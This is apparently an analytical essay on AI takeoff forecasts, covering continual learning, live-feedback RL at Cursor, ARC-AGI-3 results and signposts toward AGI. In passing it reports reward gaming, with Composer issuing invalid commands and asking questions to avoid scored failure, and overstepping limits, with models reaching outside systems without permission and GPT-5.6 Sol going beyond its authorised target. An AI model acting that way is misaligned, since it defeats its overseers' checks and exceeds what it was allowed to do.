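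Whether the switch looks like a sudden jump also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were more cost-effective at first. Similarly, a new AI method could need far fewer examples to learn a skill while costing as much per skill as language models do. Researchers would call that a breakthrough, but it would barely change a forecast based on what AI can do for a given budget.

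### Which premises decide the matter?

In case B there is little reason to expect a jump. Developers can test each increase in RL before making the next, so progress would more likely follow a steeper trend, as it did with reasoning models.

In case C, the forecast depends mainly on two of Byrnes's premises. The first is that the new method benefits little from human data or existing language models, so it stays unimpressive until late. The second is that the method needs very little further research once it becomes impressive. The overhang also matters, but Byrnes and Greenblatt both expect plenty of computing power to be available.

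Suppose a forecaster gives the first premise a probability of 0.5, and the second 0.6 if the first is true. Both then hold with a probability of 0.30. If they do, assume that AI goes from AGI to far beyond human level within a year. If they don't, AI could still get there by speeding up its own development, so use the 0.30 chance assumed earlier for case A. The total is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51,

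which is close to the 0.50 used for case C in the earlier example. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt that early versions work badly might give the second premise only 0.2. Their total would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37, not much above the figure for case A. Case C therefore implies a much faster takeoff only for someone who finds Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years fairly plausible, and that is the part of his argument with the least direct evidence.

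## What happens if AI systems learn from their work?

The takeoff Byrnes describes starts with a new algorithm, but AI could also improve quickly through continual learning, in which each copy of a model gets better at its own job and all the copies share what they learn. Today's models mostly don't learn this way because their weights stay fixed while people use them. A correction a user makes in one session has no effect on the next unless someone saves it.

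### How copies would pool their experience

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one model, some keeping accounts and others editing videos. In a month, they would do more than 800 years of work. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that such copies could feed what they learn into a central "hive mind" model. The developer would train this model on everything the copies had learned, then deploy new copies with the combined skills.

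Human accountants can pass on their experience only by teaching, which takes years. If 10,000 copies of an AI accountant each worked for a month, they could pool what they learned. But this would not substitute for a career, because no copy would have seen how a decision made in January affected the accounts in December.

### Notes and long contexts

The simplest way to make a model learn on the job is to add text to its context window, the text it can take in at once, without changing its weights. The model can pick up a task or a preference from that text. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that this resembles human learning on the job but is weaker and doesn't last as long. He thinks it might still be enough, together with what models learn in training, to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center".

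An office job that produces 30,000 tokens of text per working day would produce about 3.75 million in six months. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, several companies had context windows of one to two million tokens by early 2026. That is not far short of what six months of a text-only job would need, though video would use many more tokens.

Long contexts take a lot of memory, because the chips have to hold intermediate results for every token. Patel also told Amodei that models seem to get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei called this an engineering problem that arises partly when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they let customers use. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long-context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. But the largest windows have grown much more slowly. Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro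 could already hold about two million tokens.

An AI system can also store notes and look up the relevant ones, which takes less compute than updating its weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues that notes and context can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Dwarkesh Patel doubts this. He compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then handing written instructions to the next student. He has also seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

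Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that a comment in the code could record the reason. He adds that a model can read far longer instructions than a student can, and can write its own tools. Written notes work for anything people can put into words, but the saxophone example is about skills they can't. Software is an unusually good case for notes. Patel suggested to Amodei that AI has progressed quickly at programming because the code serves as a written memory, which many other jobs may lack. Amodei replied that a model can therefore read the code and learn what might take a new employee six months to learn.

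### Retraining on usage data

Developers can also save records of a model's work and train the next version on the successful ones. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom gives the example of Anthropic releasing a new model every month, trained on good Claude Code sessions. nathom doesn't count this as continual learning, but the difference shrinks as the updates get more frequent. In a comment on Dwarkesh Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo says that in the AI 2027 scenario, models are trained weekly and then daily on more and more data from the job. He says the method is clumsy at first, but a better one replaces it within months.

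The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores knowledge across all its weights, so training it on new material overwrites some of the old. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in old data. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. This takes little compute but, according to Transformer, only works for small changes. Richard Sutton is more optimistic, and told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" with an algorithm his group developed.

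Retraining already works fairly well for facts. Inc. Russia describes a system from Georgia Tech called Synapse, in which one language model writes news articles and practice questions about new events, and another trains on them. The experiment used invented events from the 2030s so that the answers couldn't be in any model's earlier training data. After training, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for a competing method. It was sometimes less accurate on exact numbers, for which looking up the answer in a database worked better. Learning a job also requires skills and judgement, which this experiment didn't test.

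Confidentiality makes merging harder. A law firm may be happy for a model to learn how it argues cases, but not for its competitors to benefit. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes a start-up, Engram, that trains a team's knowledge into a model's weights, giving it the knowledge of the company that an employee has after several years. That knowledge is valuable partly because other companies don't have it. The copies may therefore share general skills but keep separate much of what they learn about each customer.

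### Changing the weights during use

Researchers are also trying to let a model update its own weights as it works. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that changes its weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. A later Google design, Nested Learning, has some layers that change immediately and slower ones that protect old knowledge. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubts that this is enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that the design probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Google didn't test whether the model could learn new skills in real settings.

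In November 2026, researchers reported that a model had edited its own weights directly, without training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model got graded answers to practice problems and could test each edit before submitting it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Continual learning requires gains to accumulate, but these didn't, because every session started from the original weights. Nobody had independently replicated the result by 26 November.

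A model that keeps changing is also harder to keep safe. If it learned from every user, malicious users could teach it to misbehave. Test results from before release may no longer hold once the model's weights change. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (scychan, 2025) notes that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single fixed model. Developers may therefore hold back continual learning even after they work out how to do it.

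### Patel's case for a deployment explosion

Dwarkesh Patel spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, and rated them 5 out of 10 at tasks such as choosing clips. In his June 2025 essay, he says that when he rewrites a model's first few paragraphs, its suggestions get better for the rest of the session, but by the next session it has lost everything it learned about his style. He thinks human workers are valuable mainly because they build up this kind of knowledge and learn from their mistakes.

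In the December essay, Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so a separate training run for each would cost more than it saved. This is why he expects AGI later than many of his guests do. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even if progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on each job to automate white-collar work within five years.

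For the same reason, Patel expects enormous changes once AI can learn on the job. Copies working throughout the economy would share their lessons, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could quickly produce something that functions as a superintelligence, even without further improvement in algorithms. Such an AI might be no better than the best person at any one job, but it could do every job, which no person can. In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt cautions that the explosion could be much slower if each lesson takes a lot of computation.

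### Why Patel expects no runaway leader

By December, Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. He predicted that companies would release an early version in 2026, but that human-level learning would still be years away. Competitors could try the feature, work out how it was done and soon copy it.

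He also expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants would learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. He suggests that improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies, though he gives no numbers. As an illustration, suppose that

errors = c × N^(−0.1),

where N is the number of copies and c is a constant. Going from 1,000 copies to 1,000,000 multiplies errors by 1,000^(−0.1), or about 0.5. The extra 999,000 copies only halve the error rate, and halving it again would take a billion copies. The table shows how much depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured.

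| Exponent | Errors left after 1,000 times more copies | Errors of a rival with a tenth as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 1.3 times the leader's |
| −0.3 | 13% | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 3% | 3.2 times |

If the exponent is −0.1, a competitor with far fewer users could compensate with slightly better training. If it is −0.5, the company with the most users would have a big advantage, and Patel's argument against a runaway leader would be much weaker.

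These diminishing returns apply to copies that do the same job. If a million copies were spread evenly over 1,000 different jobs, each job would have only 1,000 copies, and each group would still be learning quickly. So Patel's two essays are compatible, because deployment could give AI a very wide range of skills even if it stopped improving much at each one.

### Does AI need to learn this way?

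Zvi thinks Patel underestimates what people could do with models that can't learn. Employers put years into training people, and an American doctor needs at least eight years of training after college. Hardly anyone puts that much effort into adapting an AI to a job, partly because a better model will soon replace it. If progress stalled, the effort would become worthwhile. Zvi also quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who thinks models' inability to learn may seem like a real limitation until somebody discovers a trick that removes it.

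Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the problem of continual learning doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. He thinks larger systems with more context will become indistinguishable from human learners. He also says that today's AI is already AGI, so part of his disagreement with Dwarkesh Patel is about definitions.

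Zvi and Lambert have a good case for forecasts of economic impact, since AI has transformed programming without continual learning. Amodei says that engineers rarely complain that Claude doesn't know their code well enough. Zvi and Lambert's case is weaker for forecasts of AGI as defined here, which has to match skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. METR's tests suggest how much experience helps. Contractors new to a software project took at least five times as long as its maintainers to resolve the same issues, even though they could read the code.

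Transformer reports that Anthropic's Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning seemed easier to solve than people thought, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel there was a good chance of solving it within one or two years. He gave roughly even odds that within one to three years, an AI video editor with six months' experience would be as good as a human one. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. He expects automated programmers to speed up the research enough that advances that seem likely in 2032 arrive several years earlier.

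### What companies have released

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports that on 6 May Anthropic announced "dreaming", which lets its agents learn from past work. The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that the feature reads an agent's existing notes and up to 100 past sessions, looks for repeated mistakes and methods that worked, and writes a new set of notes. The new notes combine the experience of many sessions as text, without changing the model's weights.

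The legal AI company Harvey's task completion rate rose about sixfold with dreaming, according to AlgeriaTech. For a sixfold rise to be possible, the agents must have completed no more than about 17% of these tasks before. The gain is impressive for better notes, but it comes from one customer and is weak evidence of how much dreaming would help with jobs that agents already do fairly well.

Other companies do change the weights. The start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their software, collect feedback on the model's work and retrain it automatically. Inc. Russia names Harvey and Nvidia among Trajectory's customers but reports no measured improvements.

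These products are the kind of partial progress that Patel predicted for 2026. No one has shown that any of them can learn an unfamiliar job over several months as a human would. With a month left in the year, Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic, unless better notes count as a satisfying solution.

### Training on live feedback

The clearest published example of learning from deployment comes from Cursor, which makes coding software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the new version before releasing it.

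In a comparison test with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Those gains are useful for a product that many people use every day, but small for so much data. By contrast, Patel's human editors learn from a handful of remarks. Jackson and colleagues say that user feedback is noisy and that the method needs large batches to make progress.

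An earlier Cursor model, which suggests code to programmers, improved more. Cursor reports that after training on live feedback, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to make one.

Composer also found ways to get better scores without doing better work. The training system originally ignored any attempt that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. Later it began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users, who notice when the work doesn't get done. That is true of visible failures,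 but a user may keep code with a hidden security flaw.

Cursor's system is a small example of the pooling mechanism, since many copies work for different people and one model learns from all of them. But it learns what programmers generally want, and most of them respond within an hour. Feedback will be slower when agents work alone for many hours, though the user will then judge finished work.

### Has usage data given any company a lasting lead?

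Patel points out that the leading AI companies keep overtaking one another, although people expected chat data and synthetic data to produce runaway leaders. If data flywheels were powerful, the company with the most users should pull ahead and stay there. The lead was still contested in November 2026, when Anthropic took the record on Epoch's capabilities index from OpenAI and OpenAI matched it within about ten days.

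This is weaker evidence than it looks. The leading companies all have huge numbers of users, so the advantages they get from usage data may roughly cancel out. They may also have made little use of the data so far. A more informative comparison is with a company whose main advantage is usage data, and Cursor comes close. It built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. In another comparison, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task and Opus cost $4.14.

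A company with many users and somebody else's pretrained model could therefore nearly catch up with the frontier in its own field, though Cursor did not take the lead. Usage data probably explains only part of Cursor's progress, since the company also used more training and harder practice tasks.

A lasting lead could come from a different loop, in which a company's models help build their successors. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and said the resulting advantage was growing gradually. METR's later estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic suggests this loop is getting stronger. The loop depends on AI's work inside the company and needs little customer data.

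### Does superintelligence need slow contact with real problems?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but argues that this would not quickly produce superintelligence in every field. An AI can't get good at most things without practising them, he says, and it has to find the problems to practise on out in the world.

For most jobs, he says, the available text describes the work without recording how someone did it. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. Training a model on books about running a company is more like training a chess program on commentary than on games. Being able to learn from fewer examples doesn't help a model if there are no relevant examples.

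Reed thinks simulation can't fill the gap either. Researchers inside a data centre would have no reliable way to tell whether a new model was better at, say, winning elections. Even in programming, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular benchmark. He also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much of the information in a market exists only once people make their choices, so a simulator can't predict how customers will react to a new product if the customers don't yet know themselves.

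One reply to Reed is that automated researchers could invent an excellent learning algorithm and let it learn after release. He doubts that they could recognise one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is his least convincing step, because researchers can test an algorithm on unfamiliar games, new programming languages or historical data it hasn't seen, and one that learns quickly in all of these would probably do well elsewhere too. People also start new jobs without having practised them, and most become competent within months.

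That reply changes how much delay to expect. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would still need real experience, but perhaps only months of it per job, and its copies could share what they learned. The need for experience would then delay broad superintelligence by years only where results take years to appear. If AI keeps needing as much feedback as Composer does, the delay would be much longer, because companies would first have to deploy huge numbers of copies.

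Amodei guesses that even a "country of geniuses in a data centre" would let a large AI company grow only three- to tenfold a year, because customers take time to adopt new products. If the number of copies grew at the same rate, a 1,000-fold increase would take about three to six years. With the illustrative exponent of −0.1, that increase would only halve the error rate. Patel expects faster adoption once AI learns like a person, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and an employer could copy a proven AI worker instead of taking a risk on an applicant. The supply of chips would still limit the number of copies.

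Companies may also restrict this contact for safety reasons. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in isolation, with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. OpenAI tightened its controls after models reached outside systems without permission.

If Reed is right, broad superintelligence would probably arrive years after automated AI research, and AI would already be working throughout the economy by then. Governments and the public would have much more warning than in Byrnes's scenario. AI could still improve very quickly at mathematics, programming and AI research before then. Zvi reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic told potential investors in November that it "may imminently" see AI dramatically accelerate its progress. Reed's argument is compatible with that, and with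 the dangers of an AI that is superhuman only at writing software and breaking into computers.

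## Which observations would tell the two cases apart?

An observation helps a forecaster choose between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other. One hypothesis here is that even RL can't take a language model far beyond the best humans, which is the strong form of the human-data cap. The other is that scaling up experience can. An impressive new record in a coding contest shouldn't change anyone's view of which side is right if both sides expected it.

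It also helps to write down the probabilities before the result comes in. Afterwards, nearly everyone can explain why their own view implied it.

### How much one observation should count

Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds and is waiting to see whether a big increase in RL on mathematics and coding also improves legal advice, which no program can score. They put the chance of this at 0.6 if scaling experience works, and at 0.3 if the cap holds and RL mostly sharpens what a model already does. These numbers are illustrative. If legal advice does improve, the probability that scaling experience works becomes

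(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67.

Only the ratio of 0.6 to 0.3 matters. It doubles whatever odds the forecaster had before, so someone who started at 10% would end at 18%. If legal advice doesn't improve, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.7, and the forecaster who started at 50% should drop to 36%.

Three such observations multiply the odds by eight, taking the forecaster from 50% to 89%, only if they are independent of one another under each hypothesis. Often they aren't. For example, GPT-6 Astra set records on several tests in September 2026, but a single improvement in its training could explain most of them.

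A forecaster can avoid counting the same evidence twice by asking how likely the second result was under each hypothesis, given the first. If that probability is 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.8 under the other, the second result moves the forecast only from 67% to 69%. Treating the two results as independent would have moved the forecast to 80%.

### Seven signposts

The table compares what to expect under each hypothesis. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar video games.

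| Signpost | If the cap holds | If scaling experience works | Latest reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving open problems | Slows when known techniques run out | Continues, with new methods | 17 of 68 hard Erdős problems solved by 29 October | Mathematics has an exact reward, which most fields lack |
| RL scaling curves | Flatten near the best human level | Keep rising past it | Rising in companies' charts, mixed in small experiments | An S-curve can look straight until it bends |
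| Transfer to tasks without checkable rewards | Small | Large, and growing with more RL | Good between kinds of computer work, partial elsewhere | Human raters may miss work better than their own |
| Improvement after deployment | Stops near the skill of the best users | Continues beyond it | Small gains at Cursor | Better notes can look like a better model |
| Spending on expert-written data | Stays high in every field | Shifts to practice environments and chips | No comparable public figures | Experts also write tasks and scoring rules for RL |
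| Learning in unfamiliar environments | Reaches human level at best | Goes far beyond the best humans | Top models solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 | Developers may have trained on similar games |
| Systems trained without human data | Eventually overtake hybrids | Have no lasting advantage over hybrids | Superhuman at board games, nothing general | A small company may fail for lack of money or time |

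Results on open problems and evidence of transfer deserve the most weight. A new mathematical method that experts can't trace to earlier human work would be hard to explain if human data capped what models can do. Strong transfer to fields without a proof checker or a set of tests would show that the gains from RL aren't limited to fields that have them.

Transfer is hard to measure, though. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in mid-October the leader, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rating of 1525, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had 1504. On Arena's chess-style scale, a 21-point lead means that people prefer the newer model about 53% of the time. This might suggest that in eight months models barely improved outside tasks with checkable answers.

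However, Opus 4.6 was only 12 points behind the leader on Arena's coding list too, within the margin of error, even though models clearly got better at coding during those months. Many users probably ask questions that both models answer well. The votes are therefore weak evidence about transfer in either direction.

In *AI #197*, Zvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. This impression fits poor transfer better, though his preference could also reflect how OpenAI designed the product.

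The evidence on expert data is also indirect. Partly (2026), which sells AI for car repair, says its specialist model identified the exact variant of 19 cars in 20, while the best general model identified 4 in 20. If this gap were typical, general models would need data from human specialists in every trade. But Partly ran the comparison itself, and its model draws on licensed data from more than 50 vehicle brands. Its advantage may come from having the right catalogue, which a highly intelligent person would also need. Its lead was much smaller at finding the right part, where it scored 75% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63%.

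### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test of that ability made up of 135 small turn-based games, only 25 of which are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

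Each game has several levels, and the score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Blind trial and error therefore earns very little credit. Later levels count for more because the player must combine what they learned in earlier ones. A limit on each level's score prevents one shortcut from making up for failures on other levels.

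The foundation set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

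### From 0.5% to 62.7%, and to 99.9%

When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the record before Claude Opus 5 was 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for that model on 24 July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra on the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember.

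Astra scored 99.9% on a different harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes, so the hidden reasoning behind each move is lost. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and condenses older parts of a long session, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning time did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

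OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that a model could solve a longstanding open problem in mathematics but do so badly at these games. Keeping the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long sessions tripled its scores. So some of the low scores in early 2026 came from how the foundation ran the test.

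Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did the same. The right figure for comparing models is 62.7%, but 99.9% is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet similarly accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark.

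Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%. These scores probably come from the Provider Adapter, so the comparable Astra score is 99.9%.

### What the games show about learning from interaction

On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI, even after models could finish the games. Astra worked out the rules of a game, recorded them in a compact notation of its own, and then planned its moves. At least in these small worlds, models no longer need far more examples than people do, contrary to the view of Sutskever and other doubters.

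In a 2025 preview of the test, the best system was StochasticGoose, a small neural network that learned by RL. It scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), but the preview used fewer games, so that score isn't comparable with later ones. A year later, models that had started from human text were far ahead, even though the games were designed to make that text useless.

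This success is compatible with the human-data cap, because ordinary people can solve every game. Astra beat the median successful player, which falls far short of outperforming the best humans at something important. It also loses whatever it learns in one game before the next, unless someone saves its notes.

Saved notes can help a model a great deal. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) describes giving Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, the manuals that GPT-5.6 had written while playing. Gemini scored 96.42, just above the 95.4 he gives for people. But these were the easier public games, and a high score with manuals for known games doesn't show that a model will learn new ones faster.

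We also can't tell from the score which part of Astra's training taught it to explore. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, RL and alignment together. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. While solving one of the foundation's puzzles, Gemini 3 referred to the colours that those tests assign to each number, although nobody had told it what they were. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ more from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

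Researchers also disagree about what the games measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend more on how well a system perceives the grid than on how well it plans. The foundation had concluded that perception wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with a suitable handmade harness. On another game, the same harness left it at 0%. If perception matters most, part of the rise in 2026 came from models getting better at reading grids of numbers, which has little to do with learning from experience.

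ARC-AGI-3 is therefore fairly strong evidence that language models can learn from interaction, but very weak evidence about the cap. Its games also have fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize says that they lack the complexity of the real world and that Astra's result isn't AGI.

### Ineffable Intelligence as a natural experiment

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, may provide a more direct test. According to The Decoder, he says the company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." Most developers combine human data with experience, whereas Silver wants to rely on RL. If the company trains a capable system this way, forecasters can compare it with systems of a similar size that learned from both.

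The company has the people and some of the hardware for a serious attempt. Kahn reports that three of its six new co-founders worked with Silver on the StarCraft program AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, has used AI to discover new RL algorithms and will run the company's work on RL. The company confirmed the hires in September. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that it has chosen Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's newest chips for its "superlearners". The money, staff and chips are evidence that the experiment is under way, but not of how it will turn out.

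The strongest evidence for Silver's view would be a system that learned without human text, became good at several very different kinds of work, and then overtook a hybrid trained with similar computing power. That would repeat AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master on a much larger scale and suggest that starting from human data holds a system back. An early sign would be a system that learned one environment faster because it had practised in others. Another superhuman game player would add little evidence, since DeepMind showed years ago that RL can produce those.

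If the company had to add a pretrained language model to get useful results, that would count against Silver's approach. So would a system that never got beyond games and simulators despite having plenty of computing power. Forecasters should decide in advance what counts as adding human data, since the people who write the simulator or choose the reward also supply human knowledge.

Success would be much stronger evidence than failure. Suppose the chance of a convincing general result by the end of 2028 is 15% if human data holds systems back, and 3% if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, success would raise the probability that human data holds systems back to 83%, while failure would lower it only to 47%. These numbers are illustrative, but a new company with an ambitious plan will probably miss such a deadline whether or not its theory is right.

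Sutton's Oak Lab is a second experiment of this kind. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed think the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a system has to keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, systems that learn continually should come to outperform fixed models where conditions keep changing, and forecasters could test this before superintelligence arrives.

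### How Newman's indicators turned out

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman describes a slow and a fast path to AGI and lists signs that would show which one the world is on. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. On the slow path, reasoning models improve mainly at neatly defined tasks, agents disappoint for years, and the world in 2035 looks broadly familiar. On the fast path, AGI could come a few years after 2025, though Newman finds it hard to imagine before the end of 2028.

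He said that on the fast path, many of his indicators should show major progress in 2025, and nearly all of them should in 2026. The table gives a rough assessment for late 2026, based mostly on evidence from earlier sections.

| Indicator | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Reasoning improves to superhuman scores on very hard tests | Yes, in mathematics |
| The same training works on tasks without clear answers | Partly |
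| AI does work that doesn't fit into one tidy chat | Yes in programming, less elsewhere |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and resists trickery | Unclear |
| Many people use agents that work alone for hours | Yes in software, less elsewhere |
| Users hand over longer and longer tasks | Yes in software |
| AI adapts to a workplace as a new employee would | Not yet |
| A larger model brings a broad advance, preferably in 2025 | Probably, but in 2026 |
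| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Yes |
| About one breakthrough a year as big as reasoning models | None that is clear from published work |

Outsiders can't easily judge how robust a model is. OpenAI reports that when a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but it comes from the company's own test, which doesn't measure whether strangers can trick the model.

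Newman's standard for confirming the fast path, "nearly all" of the list, hasn't been met. The slow path seems to fit the evidence even less well, because he expected tasks that take people more than a few hours to be especially difficult for AI on that path, and METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours by May 2026. The clearest failures on the list are adapting to a workplace and finding a new breakthrough. Newman thought a fast timeline would specifically need a breakthrough in continual learning, which the sceptics also consider missing. He allowed that AI's superhuman strengths might make up for one or two weaknesses.

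Newman considered the speed-up of AI research the most important question, but doubted that outsiders could observe it. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed. On Newman's slow path, AI also doubles the speed of the people looking for breakthroughs, though this is a weaker claim than doubling the speed of overall progress. A twofold speed-up therefore does little to tell his scenarios apart, though a fivefold one would help much more.

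His list was designed to separate fast from slow timelines, so some of its indicators don't help settle the dispute about human data. Data-centre spending, for example, rises whether companies are scaling up learning from imitation, from experience or from both. Several indicators also reflect the same underlying change, that agents have become reliable enough to work alone, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

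### Signs that separate nothing

A saturated benchmark is the most popular sign of this kind. A model can reach the same perfect score by imitating expert solutions, practising with a reward or training on millions of similar problems. The score may not even show that the model has the general skill the designers meant to test. For example, ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

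OpenAI has suggested tracking AI progress by how well its base models predict human text. Improvement on this measure wouldn't tell the two cases apart either, because both sides expect larger models to imitate people better. They disagree about what happens once imitation is very good.

Silly mistakes don't do much to distinguish the two cases either. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may still prove a new theorem, and people on both sides expect models' abilities to stay uneven for some time. The mistakes become informative only if someone tracks one kind over several generations of models and finds that more RL doesn't reduce it.
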